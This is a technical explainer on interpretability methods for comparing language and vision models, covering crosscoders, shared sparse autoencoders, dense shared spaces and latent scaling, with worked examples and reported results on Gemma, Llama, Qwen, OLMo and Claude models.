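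A strict limit on active latents can stop latents from forming early in training, when few of them are useful. The Llama–Qwen run therefore began with 1,000 active latents per input and reduced the number to 200 over the first 5,000 of its 100,000 steps. Latents can also stop activating permanently, which wastes part of the dictionary. The training program marked a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activity, then used an extra loss term to train dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed. Minder and colleagues use a similar loss term.

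### The first experiments

Lindsey and colleagues first compared the layers of a single 18-layer model. Most latents had their longest decoder vector at one layer, with vectors that got shorter, often gradually, in the layers before and after it. The vector's direction usually changed too, even across layers where the vector stayed long. A method that identifies features by direction could therefore mistake one feature for several, which is a good reason to give each latent a separate decoder vector for every layer or network.

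A crosscoder with 1 million latents was trained on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, the version before fine-tuning. The relative decoder norms separated the latents into three clear groups: those exclusive to the base model, those exclusive to the fine-tuned model, and those shared by both. Each network had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive latents, so more than 99% of the latents were exclusive to neither.

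Some of the exclusive latents made sense. Several in the base model represented conversations unlike those Claude is trained to have, including one active on dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. But these were selected examples, and Lindsey and colleagues could not easily interpret most of the exclusive latents. They had more success when they started from a token of interest and looked at the latents active on it. The experiment showed that the method could list differences between the models, but it did not establish that most of the listed differences were useful.

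A fine-tuned model starts out with its base model's coordinates, so the directions of a shared latent's two decoder vectors can be compared. The two vectors were closely aligned for almost all shared latents, which suggests that these latents represent the same property and play the same role in both networks. But for a few thousand shared latents, the correlation was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way, but did not investigate further. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues repeated the comparison on smaller models and found that poorly aligned latents often responded to a single token in a specific context. The relative decoder norm misses such cases because it doesn't measure direction.

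The nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents are odd, because there is no obvious reason for fine-tuning to add as many features as it removes. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues kept finding this symmetry, so they trained crosscoders on synthetic activations with a chosen number of exclusive features in each network. The numbers of exclusive latents followed the true proportions, so the method does not produce the symmetry automatically. Removing chat transcripts from the real training data cut the number of exclusive latents by about 20%, but the two counts stayed as close as before. The open-source crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B also produced three groups, but it had roughly four times as many latents exclusive to the chat model as to the base model. The symmetry may therefore come from Anthropic's models or training set-up.

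Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found a possible cause in another synthetic test. They gave both networks the same features but made some of them active at different times in each network. The crosscoder represented these features as exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each network. If this happens in real models, some exclusive latents stand for properties that both networks represent but use in different contexts.

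The last experiment covered three models of increasing size, with ten evenly spaced layers from each. Including many layers avoids having to guess which ones correspond. Each latent had 30 decoder vectors, one for every combination of model and layer. Lindsey and colleagues listed the 30 lengths for each latent and looked for common patterns with nonnegative matrix factorization, a technique that approximates many lists as mixtures of a few basic ones. They used four patterns:

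- the early layers of all three models
- the later layers of all three models
- the middle layers of the smallest model
- the middle layers of the two larger models

They took this as a sign that larger models develop new kinds of representation in their middle layers. This is an interesting hint, but they chose the number four themselves, and another number might have grouped the layers differently. They also hadn't yet examined the latents behind each pattern, so the result doesn't show what the larger models represent that the smallest does not.

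### What one common code rules out

A crosscoder computes only one activity per latent for each input, so it cannot measure whether two networks agree about a latent. Ognev and colleagues similarly point out that when a method chooses the active latents from all the networks together, part of any measured agreement comes from that joint choice.

Even a relative decoder norm near 0.5 is weak evidence that both networks represent the same property. Suppose A represents legal language and B does not, but B does represent formality. A latent has an activity of 1 on legal text, and B's formality feature has strength 1 in 60% of those places. If no other latent accounts for formality there, the decoder vector that minimises B's average error points in the formality direction and has length 0.6. If the latent's decoder vector for A has length 1, its relative decoder norm is 1/1.6, or about 0.63.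 Researchers who count latents with values from 0.3 to 0.7 as shared, as some have done, would conclude that both networks represent legal language.

The decoder lengths also don't indicate which network activates a latent. In the worked example, changing the encoder vectors to (1, 0) for A and (0, 0) for B would leave latent 1's activity at 2 and its relative decoder norm at 0.5, even though B would no longer influence the latent. *fmxcoders* (2026) found a similar mismatch in standard crosscoders that compare the layers of a model. Their decoder lengths are spread evenly over the layers, but only one or two layers on average determine whether a latent is active. Crosscoders for two networks use the same kind of encoder, so each network's contribution to the pre-activation is worth checking there too.

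A single activity also fixes the ratio between a latent's contributions to the two networks. Latent 1 always adds as much to B as to A. If a property has strength 2 in A but strength 1 in B on some input, latent 1 can't rebuild both correctly. The crosscoder needs a second latent, exclusive to A, to make up the difference, even though both networks represent the property. Minder and colleagues also note that a crosscoder cannot separate features learned in fine-tuning from older ones that have become active in different contexts. An SAE trained on the base model can help, at least when the fine-tuned model is close enough for the SAE to work on it too. Lindsey and colleagues note that applying such an SAE to both models shows which latents are active in one and silent in the other on a given prompt.

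The most practical restriction is that the encoder needs activations from both networks. If B's activation is missing and the program substitutes zeros, latent 1's activity falls from 2 to 1, and A's reconstruction becomes (1, 1). Monitoring A with the crosscoder therefore requires running B on the same text. The crosscoder also does not support cross-reconstruction, which would rebuild B's activation from a code computed on A alone. It is the only shared dictionary in Ognev and colleagues' comparison without a cross-reconstruction score.

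An encoder can be trained to work from a single source. Lindsey and colleagues did this within one model, around an MLP block, a part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately. Their encoder received only the activation before the block, while the decoder had to rebuild both that activation and the block's output. The relative decoder norms again formed three groups, including a group of latents that contributed only to the output. The encoder could compute these latents because the block computes its output from the activation that the encoder received. Network B's activation is not computed from A's, so an encoder restricted to A could capture only the properties of B that A's activation happens to predict.

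## Separate encoders trained to produce the same code

A crosscoder can't encode one network's activations without the other's. The alternative is to train a separate encoder for each network, $E_A$ and $E_B$, to produce the same code from matched activations. A researcher can then encode either network alone. The two codes for a text can still differ, so comparing them measures how closely the networks agree on each latent.

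### Agreement without information

The obvious objective is to make the distance between the two codes small, averaged over all matched pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{agree}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert E_A(x^A) - E_B(x^B) \big\rVert^2$$

Two encoders that ignore their inputs and always output zeros achieve the lowest possible loss, 0. Their codes agree perfectly but contain no information about the text. Researchers call this failure "collapse". It can also happen gradually, because halving both codes cuts the loss to a quarter without making the networks any more alike.

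One remedy is to fix how much each entry of a code must vary. Canonical correlation analysis, a classical statistical method, looks for combinations of two sets of measurements that correlate as strongly as possible. Andrew, Arora and colleagues (2013), in *Deep Canonical Correlation Analysis*, replaced its linear combinations with two neural networks and trained both together to maximise the total correlation between their outputs. The method relies on a whitening constraint. Over the whole dataset, each entry of a code must have mean 0 and variance 1, and it must be uncorrelated with the other entries of the same code. For codes with $k$ entries, the objective above then becomes

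$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{agree}} = 2k - 2\sum_{i=1}^{k} \rho_i$$

where $\rho_i$ is the correlation between entry $i$ of A's code and entry $i$ of B's. Making the distance small now means making the correlations large. A constant entry has variance 0, which breaks the constraint. The ban on correlated entries matters too, since without it all $k$ entries could repeat one property that is easy to match, such as the language of the text.

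Contrastive training prevents collapse by adding wrong answers. For a batch of $n$ texts, it compares A's code for text $i$ with B's codes for all $n$ texts, and the loss is low only if the matching code is clearly the most similar:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between A's code for text $i$ and B's code for text $j$, and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates similar codes. *One Adapter Pair per Model* uses batches of 4,096 texts and a $\tau$ of 0.07. If the codes are constant, all the similarities are equal and the loss is log 4,096, about 8.3. If every code pointed the same way as its match and at right angles to all the others, the loss would be about 0.003.

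Whitening and contrastive training both let the encoders discard most of an activation. Telling 4,096 texts apart, for example, may take only a fraction of its content. Training a decoder to reconstruct the activation from the code penalizes this loss. If the code is the same for every text, the decoder can output only one vector, which at best is the average activation, with an FVE of 0. In *On Deep Multi-View Representation Learning*, Wang, Arora and colleagues (2015) got their best results on most tasks by combining reconstruction with deep canonical correlation analysis.

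If each network's activations are rebuilt only from that network's own code, training produces two unrelated autoencoders. Cross-reconstruction connects the codes by requiring B's decoder to rebuild B's activation from A's code, and A's decoder to rebuild A's activation from B's code.

Even this doesn't force the codes to agree if there are enough entries for the two networks to use different ones. Suppose a code has 200 entries, and A's encoder uses only the first 100 while B's uses only the last 100. Each decoder can learn a separate set of vectors for each half, so all four reconstructions can be good even though no entry is ever active for both networks. A sparse dictionary with tens of thousands of latents has plenty of room for such a split. The methods below differ mainly in how they discourage it.

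### A dense shared space

*One Adapter Pair per Model* combines self-reconstruction and cross-reconstruction with a contrastive term that has a tenth of their weight. Each network has one linear map into a common 3,072-dimensional space and another out of it. All the networks share two small nonlinear modules, which process the code on the way in and on the way out. The code is dense, meaning nearly all its entries are nonzero for every text. The method whitens the networks' activations beforehand, but this doesn't prevent collapse, because an encoder can still produce the same output whatever the whitened inputs are.

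The design uses one encoder and one decoder per network, rather than separate maps for every pair of networks. With four networks, the four encoders and four decoders can map activations between all 16 combinations of source and target network, including from a network back to itself. The training data contained about 1.4 million matched positions from web text, instructions, code and mathematics.

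The codes agreed closely in a version trained on five models. For held-out positions from the same kinds of text as the training data, the nearest of 3,600 codes from another model belonged to the same text at least 99.8% of the time. On 3,600 texts about nine topics and behaviours that were absent from the training data, the figure was 64% to 79%, and the right text was among the ten nearest 81% to 90% of the time. Many of those texts closely resembled one another, so when the nearest code belonged to the wrong text, that text was often similar to the right one.

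OLMo-2-7B's codes matched the other models' almost perfectly, but its self-reconstruction FVE was only 0.77, compared with about 0.99 for four of the other models. OLMo's activations have 4,096 entries, so compressing them into a 3,072-dimensional code loses some information. Training could still minimize the contrastive term without that information.

These scores also come from models chosen because they were easy to align. Before training, a screening test fitted a linear map between each candidate and Llama 3.2 3B, then checked how often the mapped activation landed nearest to the right text. Four candidates scored above 98% and were kept. The other five, including Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B, scored below 5% and were excluded. Using a Qwen model as the reference gave the same split. But failing this test doesn't prove that a model has nothing in common with the others. Ognev and colleagues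 included the smaller Gemma 3 1B in their dictionary and rebuilt its activations well from other models' codes. They used a different layer and a sparse code, so the two results don't directly conflict.

### Why the axes of a dense code mean nothing

Entry 7 of a dense shared code has no more meaning than entry 7 of a residual stream, and for the same reason. Multiplying every encoder's output by an invertible matrix $M$ changes nothing if every decoder first applies the inverse:

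$$D_B\big(M^{-1} M\, E_A(x^A)\big) = D_B\big(E_A(x^A)\big)$$

All the self- and cross-reconstructions stay the same. The contrastive term rules out some choices of $M$, because stretching the space changes the cosine similarities. Rotations leave all the similarities unchanged, though, so the loss doesn't favor any set of axes. The networks share a space, but someone still has to find the direction in it that corresponds to any given property.

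Some tools, such as probes, find their own directions. A probe is a simple classifier that detects one property from activations, and training it amounts to choosing a direction. *One Adapter Pair per Model* trained one probe for each of nine properties, such as toxicity and sentiment, on codes from four models at once. These probes scored 0.966 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.963 for probes trained on each model's own activations. A dense space is therefore enough for properties that a researcher can name and illustrate with labelled examples, but it doesn't produce a list of features that nobody thought to look for.

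Sparsity gives the latent space the preferred axes it would otherwise lack, because rotating a sparse code generally makes it less sparse. For example, rotating (2, 0) by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 1.41), which has two active entries instead of one. A TopK rule that allows a single active latent excludes the rotated code, and an L1 penalty rises from 2λ to 2.83λ. The changes that always keep a code sparse are much more limited and don't mix one latent with another. A researcher can renumber the latents, in the same way for every network, or rescale a latent and adjust its decoder vectors to match.

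Sparsity makes an axis worth interpreting, but the axis can still fail to match one feature. Ognev and colleagues found two separate latents for the word "United" in their shared dictionary, and even SAEs trained on the same network learn different latents when their seeds differ.

A researcher can also build a sparse code on top of a dense one. *One Adapter Pair per Model* does this by training a sparse autoencoder on four models' codes from the frozen shared space. One latent was active on number words in several models and another on nationalities, though both came from a group selected for high overlap.

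The two-stage method lost more of each network's behaviour than a dedicated SAE did. Replacing a network's activation with the shared SAE's reconstruction raised its next-token loss by 0.19 to 0.35 nats, the natural-logarithm unit of prediction loss, while dedicated SAEs raised it by 0.06 to 0.09. The paper describes this as retaining at least 95.7% of the dedicated SAEs' usefulness on those four models, but it measures both against a lenient baseline, replacing the activation with zeros, which raises the loss by 4.8 to 8.7 nats. The dense space alone caused almost no increase, so the increase came from the sparse stage. A likely reason is that this SAE minimises its error in the shared coordinates, where a small error may have a large effect on one network.

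### One network encodes and all decode

Thasarathan and colleagues learned a sparse shared code in a single stage. Their universal sparse autoencoder (USAE) has one TopK encoder and one decoder per network. Each training step works as follows:

1. Pick one network at random.
2. Encode its activations with its own encoder, keeping the k largest latents.
3. Decode this one code into every network's activation space.
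4. Add up the reconstruction errors and update the encoder and decoder of the network picked in step 1.

One option was to encode with all the networks at every step, but that takes too much memory and computing time. Another was to pick a random pair, one to encode and one to decode, but this converged slowly. Because every code comes from a single network, each encoder works on its own from the start of training.

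The procedure favours shared features. Three networks give nine combinations of encoder and decoder. A latent for a feature that all three networks represent can reduce the error in all nine, while a latent for a feature that only one represents can reduce it in just one. When the number of active latents is fixed, the code is therefore less likely to include features found in only one network.

The main experiment used three image models that were trained in quite different ways. DinoV2 learned without labels from different crops of the same pictures, SigLIP learned to match images with text, and a vision transformer (ViT) learned to classify ImageNet photographs. All three divide a picture into small patches and compute an activation for each. The USAE had 6,144 latents and was trained on the models' final-layer activations on the ImageNet training set. Training took about three days on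 one graphics processor.

Cross-reconstruction scores were positive for every pair of networks, though lower than the self-reconstruction scores. A positive score means only that the reconstruction is more accurate than using the average activation. Self-reconstruction was best for DinoV2, which was also the easiest for separate SAEs to reconstruct, with an FVE of about 0.8 compared with 0.7 for the other two.

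To measure how widely the networks shared each latent, Thasarathan and colleagues counted the patches on which it was active in each network. They turned the counts into proportions $p^m$ that add up to 1 and computed the normalised entropy:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 3} \sum_{m=1}^{3} p^m \log p^m$$

$H$ is 1 if the latent is active equally often in all three networks and 0 if it is active in only one. If it is active equally often in two networks and never in the third, $H$ is log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63. The distribution of $H$ had one peak at 1, with more than 1,000 latents, and another near 0.6. Many latents therefore seem to be shared by all three networks, and many others mainly by two. Few had values below 0.2, as expected from the training procedure, and these included latents that were active only in DinoV2, on converging perspective lines.

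Entropy doesn't measure whether a latent is active on the same patches in all three networks, so they also computed the share of a latent's active patches in one network on which it was active in both of the others. This share was 27% for DinoV2, 33% for the ViT and 34% for SigLIP. It was higher for the latents that mattered most to reconstruction, at 50% to 80% for roughly the top hundred. So even when a latent is active equally often in all three networks, it may often be active on different patches.

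Thasarathan and colleagues concluded that the most important latents are also highly universal. They measured importance as the squared length of a latent's average contribution to the reconstruction. Its correlation with the number of patches on which all three networks activated the latent was 0.63 over all latents, and 0.89 among those with more than 1,000 such patches. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a frequently active latent has a larger average contribution and more chances to be active in all three networks at once. Training also strengthens the correlation by favoring latents that help reconstruct every network's activations. The correlation describes the dictionary well, but it is weak evidence that the networks themselves rely most on what they have in common.

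They also matched the USAE's decoder vectors to those of SAEs trained on each network separately. At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.5, 38% of latents had a match for the ViT, 26% for DinoV2 and 23% for SigLIP. They took the low overlap as a sign that universal training finds concepts that separate training misses. But separate SAEs also differ from one another, so without comparing two runs on the same network, it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from sharing a code.

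A shared latent can also show how each network represents the same concept. For a latent such as "curves", the researchers generated one image per network to activate the latent as strongly as possible. For simple shapes and textures, the patterns in DinoV2's images were much larger than those in the other two networks' images, so the networks responded most strongly to different versions of the same concept.

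### Selecting the same latents for every network

A USAE does not directly make two encoders activate the same latents, so the dictionary can still split. *SPARC* (2025) prevents the split during training by choosing one set of active latents for all the networks. As Ognev and colleagues describe it, each network's encoder produces a full code, the codes are added, and a single TopK over the sum selects the latents that stay active in every network. Each network keeps its own values for those latents. The loss includes cross-reconstruction, so these values must also work with the other networks' decoders.

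SPARC first scales every activation to length 1. In Ognev and colleagues' run, this kept the selection balanced, with each of four language models supplying 21% to 28% of the sum. But because scaling discards an activation's original length, the decoders could rebuild only its direction.

Ognev and colleagues wanted to keep the lengths, so their method, SharedSAE, balances the selection at a later stage. It divides each network's code by its own length before adding, and uses the result only to choose the latents. An example with two networks, three latents and two active places shows the effect:

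| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's code (length 5) | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| B's code (length 100) | 80 | 0 | 60 |
| Plain sum | 83 | 4 | 60 |
| Sum after dividing each code by its length | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The plain sum selects latents 1 and 3, the two that B would use on its own, and A loses its strongest latent. After the division, the method selects latents 1 and 2. The selected latents keep their original values, so A's decoder receives (3, 4, 0) and B's receives (80, 0, 0). Joint selection is a compromise, and in this case B loses latent 3.

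The decoder vectors in SharedSAE all have length 1, so a latent's strength appears only in the codes. Because the relative decoder norm would be 0.5 for every latent, a researcher has to look at the codes to find out which networks use a given latent.

A's values are far too small for B's decoder, so for cross-reconstruction SharedSAE multiplies A's code by the ratio of the two code lengths, which is 100/5 = 20 in the example. A's (3, 4, 0) becomes (60, 80, 0), whereas B's own selected code is (80, 0, 0). The scaled code has a suitable overall size but the wrong pattern, and the resulting error pushes the two encoders towards the same relative strengths.

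With $N$ networks, the loss averages the self-reconstruction errors and the cross-reconstruction errors separately and adds them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m} \text{err}(m \to m) + \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{m \neq m'} \text{err}(m \to m')$$

Each error is the squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction, divided by the activation's squared length. Four networks have four self-reconstruction errors and twelve cross-reconstruction errors. A small additional term revives dead latents.

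The last component trains the encoders to work when only one network is run. If training always selected latents from the combined codes, an encoder would never have to rank the right latents highest by itself. SharedSAE therefore selects from the combined codes in only half of the training steps. In the other half, it picks one network at random, selects the latents from that network's code alone, and applies the selection to all the networks.

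Ognev and colleagues removed or changed these components one at a time. They ran these experiments on an earlier, smaller set-up with 800,000 positions, 256 active latents and ten passes over the data, and did not repeat them at full scale. Self-reconstruction in the table is the average FVE as a share of what dedicated SAEs achieved.

| Change to the full design | Self-reconstruction | Cross-network FVE |
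|---|---|---|
| None | 0.945 | 0.602 |
| Joint selection in every step | 0.930 | 0.595 |
| No cross-reconstruction errors in the loss | 0.943 | 0.042 |
| One learned scale per network instead of the exact ratio | 0.906 | 0.545 |
| No rescaling between networks | −3.03 | −42.1 |

When the cross-reconstruction errors were left out of the training loss, each network was reconstructed from its own code almost as well as before, but one network's code was of little use for reconstructing another. Choosing the same latents for all the networks is therefore not enough to make the codes interchangeable. Making them interchangeable also has little effect on self-reconstruction.

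Random solo selection during training made little difference to the averages in the table, but it raised Gemma 3's FVE from 0.155 to 0.727 when Gemma's own code selected the latents. Using it in a quarter of the training steps gave 0.713. Normalising the codes before adding them had a smaller effect on reconstruction, raising average FVE from 0.919 to 0.930 without random solo selection.

The rescaling and joint selection both weaken the claim that A's code alone can rebuild B's activation, because both require running B. The exact rescaling ratio depends on the length of B's code, and joint selection uses B's code to choose the latents. The full-size version's cross-network FVE of 0.749 relied on both. In a stricter test, Ognev and colleagues selected latents from A's code alone and used one fixed scale per pair of networks. They decoded A's code for B, replaced B's activation with the result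 and measured B's next-token loss. On a scale where 0 is the loss with the average activation and 1 is the loss with the original one, A's code scored between 0.92 and 0.96, compared with 0.95 to 0.97 for B's own code. The translation therefore works without B's code, at least for predicting the next token.

### How well the shared codes reconstruct each network

The full-size comparison used four base models: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Every dictionary had 32,768 latents, with 128 active per input, and all methods trained on the same 3.9 million positions. The reference was a dedicated SAE for each model. The last column uses the next-token scale from the test above, with each network's activation replaced by its own reconstruction.

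| Method | Mean FVE | Gemma 3 | Mean of the other three | Next-token score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated SAEs | 0.831 | 0.868 | 0.819 | 0.963 |
| SharedSAE, solo selection | 0.803 | 0.821 | 0.798 | 0.957 |
| SharedSAE, joint selection | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.790 | – |
| USAE | 0.760 | 0.787 | 0.751 | 0.925 |
| SPARC, joint selection | 0.732 | 0.631 | 0.766 | – |
| SPARC, solo selection | 0.613 | 0.251 | 0.734 | 0.770 |
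| Crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.233 | 0.687 | 0.882 |

SharedSAE came close to the dedicated SAEs, and it did slightly better with solo selection than with joint selection because most networks do better when their latents are selected separately. The gap is wider when measured by the divergence between a network's original next-token probabilities and those it produces from the reconstruction. This measure is stricter because a network's individual predictions can shift noticeably while its average loss stays nearly the same. The divergence averaged 0.330 for SharedSAE and 0.274 for the dedicated SAEs. For Qwen3 alone, it was 0.309 compared with 0.186.

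SharedSAE has 478 million trainable parameters, the same as four dedicated SAEs, because each network still needs its own encoder and decoder. But sharing leaves only 32,768 latents to describe, instead of four times as many. Reconstruction doesn't show whether those latents stand for the same property in every network. When Ognev and colleagues tested this, only a frequently used core of USAE's latents matched across networks.

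Gemma 3 accounts for much of the spread between the methods. Without it, SPARC with solo selection is 0.064 behind SharedSAE instead of 0.190, and SPARC with joint selection beats USAE. Gemma has by far the largest activations of the four models, but SPARC had already removed differences in activation length. SPARC's failure on Gemma with solo selection looks more like SharedSAE's failure when trained without random solo selection.

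The comparison needs some caution because SharedSAE's developers ran all the baselines. They trained every method until its validation score levelled off or it had made 64 passes over the data, which is fairer than giving each the same short run. For SPARC, they used its developers' released code, with a few settings changed to match the other methods. They also gave SPARC the true length of each activation when scoring it. With one fixed length per network, its mean FVE falls to 0.643 for joint selection and 0.490 for solo selection.

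The other two baselines are less certain. Ognev and colleagues wrote their own version of USAE. They state in one part of their paper that no released code was available, and in another that their version follows the released code step by step. USAE was also designed for image models, and they had to choose some of its training settings themselves.

The crosscoder is also their own implementation. They report in the appendix that they checked it against the numbers in the original work, but they give no training recipe for it, although they do for USAE and SPARC. Because the activations differ so much in length, the crosscoder's score of 0.233 on Gemma may reflect the scaling as much as the method.

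## Telling shared features from features of one network

Researchers who want to know how two networks differ usually sort a crosscoder's latents by relative decoder norm. For example, if a latent's decoder vector has zero length in the base model, they treat the latent as a feature that fine-tuning introduced. When the base model doesn't represent a feature, the latent has nothing to contribute there, and its vector should shrink to zero. But training with an L1 penalty can also produce a zero vector when the base model does represent the feature, so a zero vector doesn't show that fine-tuning introduced it.

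### Sorting latents by decoder length

For Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues classified latents as chat-only if they scored at least 0.9 on their version of the scale, base-only if they scored at most 0.1, and shared if they scored between 0.4 and 0.6. They trained one crosscoder with an L1 penalty and another with BatchTopK, using the same data from the same layer. Each had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per input.

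| Label | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| No label | 15,546 | 11,216 |

Both columns are for the same two models, so the 24-fold difference in the number of chat-only latents must come largely from how the crosscoders were trained.

Choosing better cut-offs can't show which count is right. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) chooses new cut-offs for every run by fitting a mixture model, which treats the distribution of relative norms as several overlapping groups and places the boundaries between them. This adapts to the shape of the distribution but still assumes that the groups are real. Minder and colleagues concluded that the three clean groups in an L1 crosscoder are produced by its loss. They had already become suspicious because relatively few of the chat-only latents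 were interpretable, a problem Lindsey and colleagues also had with Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Complete shrinkage

The L1 penalty multiplies each latent's activity by the summed lengths of its decoder vectors, so lengthening a vector lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it increases the penalty. A weak contribution may not reduce the error enough.

Take a feature that adds a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activation and a vector of length 0.3, in the same direction, to the base model's. A latent has an activity of 1 whenever the feature is present, and the penalty's weight λ is 0.8. If the latent's decoder vector for the base model has length $c$, it adds this much to the loss on each of those inputs:

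$$(0.3 - c)^2 + 0.8\,c$$

| Length $c$ | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (correct) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |

For a contribution of true length $s$, the total is lowest when the vector has length $s - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. The chat model's vector therefore shrinks from 1 to 0.6, while the base model's shrinks to zero. On the scale that Minder and colleagues use, the latent moves from 0.85, below the chat-only cut-off, to 1.

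They call this complete shrinkage. Ordinary SAEs have a milder version of the problem, in which the L1 penalty makes reconstructed features too weak. In a crosscoder, the penalty acts on two vectors of different lengths, and the shorter one can shrink to zero while the other stays nonzero. The missing 0.3 then becomes part of the base model's reconstruction error.

### Latent decoupling

A latent's decoder vector for one model can also be zero when the crosscoder reconstructs the feature perfectly in both models, because the summed penalty is the same for one shared latent as for two exclusive latents, one for each model, that together give the same reconstruction.

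In practice, the two models often represent a feature on overlapping but different sets of texts. Imagine ten texts on which at least one model represents sarcasm, always with strength 1. Both models represent it on six of them, only the chat model on two, and only the base model on the other two. The crosscoder can store sarcasm in two ways:

| | Penalty (before multiplying by λ) | Latent activations |
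|---|---|---|
| Shared, chat-only and base-only latents | 6 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 16 | 6 + 2 + 2 = 10 |
| Chat-only and base-only latents | 8 × 1 + 8 × 1 = 16 | 8 + 8 = 16 |

Both ways give exact reconstructions and the same penalty, but the second uses two dictionary places instead of three, so training may favor it when places are scarce. The chat-only latent is then active on eight texts and has a zero vector in the base model, even though the base model represents sarcasm on six of those eight. Minder and colleagues call this latent decoupling. It may explain why, in the experiment by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, synthetic features that two networks shared but used at different times ended up as exclusive latents.

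BatchTopK changes both calculations. It doesn't penalize decoder length, so a vector of length 0.3 can stay at 0.3. It also limits the number of latent activations, and the version with a shared latent uses 10 instead of 16, which leaves six for other features. That version still needs an extra place in the dictionary, so training with BatchTopK should favor it only if the limit on activations matters more than the number of places.

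### Latent scaling

To find out how many chat-only latents are false, Minder and colleagues needed a test that doesn't rely on the base model's decoder vector. Their method, latent scaling, takes the latent's chat decoder vector $d$ and measures how much of it the base activations contain. For a latent with activity $f_i$ on input $i$, and a target vector $y_i$ such as the base model's activation, it finds the single multiplier $\beta$ that minimises

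$$\sum_i \lVert \beta f_i\, d - y_i \rVert^2 = \beta^2 \lVert d \rVert^2 \sum_i f_i^2 \;-\; 2\beta \sum_i f_i\,(d \cdot y_i) \;+\; \sum_i \lVert y_i \rVert^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i f_i\,(d \cdot y_i)}{\lVert d \rVert^2 \sum_i f_i^2}$$

This is the slope of an ordinary least-squares fit, so it needs no further training. If $d$ has length 1, the latent's activation is always 0 or 1, and the feature's strength in the target is always 0 or $\alpha$, then $\beta$ equals $\alpha$ times the fraction of the latent's active inputs on which the feature is present.

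A value above zero for the base model doesn't prove that it represents the feature. In superposition, directions overlap, and a latent for something new may correlate with older features. Minder and colleagues therefore compare the two models by taking the ratio

$$\nu = \frac{\beta^{\text{base}}}{\beta^{\text{chat}}}$$

A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. In the sarcasm example, the base model represents the feature on six of the eight texts that activate the chat-only latent, so $\nu$ is 0.75. In the shrinkage example, $\nu$ is 0.3.

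The overall ratio shows when a latent is falsely classed as chat-only, but not why. To find the cause, Minder and colleagues calculate the ratio twice more with different targets. The reconstruction ratio uses the crosscoder's reconstructions of the two models' activations in place of the activations themselves. It is high if other latents reconstruct the feature in the base model, as happens in decoupling. The error ratio uses what remains of each activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. It is high if the base model contains the feature but no other latent accounts for it, as in complete shrinkage.

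| Latent | Overall ratio | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuinely chat-specific | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shrinkage example | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Decoupling example | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Equally shared | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Minder and colleagues counted a chat-only latent as genuinely chat-specific if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5. The cut-offs are a judgement, but the ratios are meaningful because, across latents, they correlated strongly with how much the scaled latent reduced the error in the base model compared with the chat model.

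Latent scaling tests for the chat model's direction in the base model, so it works only if the two models use the same coordinates. A fine-tuned model mostly keeps the base model's coordinates. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 61% of shared latents had decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with 90% in the L1 crosscoder. If the base model represented a feature as strongly as the chat model, but in a direction with a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to the chat model's, and other latents reconstructed it there, the reconstruction ratio would be 0.4 and the error ratio 0. Latent scaling would then wrongly classify the latent as chat-specific. For two networks with unrelated coordinates, a low ratio would be very weak evidence that a latent is specific to one network, unless someone first mapped one network's activations into the other's space.

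### L1 against BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues calculated the ratios for all 3,176 chat-only latents of the L1 crosscoder, using 50 million tokens. The ratio was above 0.6 for 2,132 of them (67%). Their error ratios reached only about 0.5, so decoupling was probably the more common fault, although shrinkage was substantial too. Only one of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134 chat-only latents was false by the same standard. The BatchTopK crosscoder also reconstructed the activations slightly better, with an FVE of about 0.88 compared with 0.84.

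They found direct evidence of decoupling by comparing the chat vectors of chat-only latents with the base vectors of base-only latents. In the L1 crosscoder, 109 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of these pairs were active mainly in different contexts, while others overlapped heavily. The non-overlapping pairs suggest that the two models sometimes represent a concept in the same way but use it on different texts. This is a real difference between the models, but the label "chat-only" misdescribes it. Matching pairs account for only a small part of the 2,132 false latents. For most of the others, several base latents together presumably represent what a single matching latent would.

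The same contrast appeared in four other comparisons. A latent counts as false here if its ratio is above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
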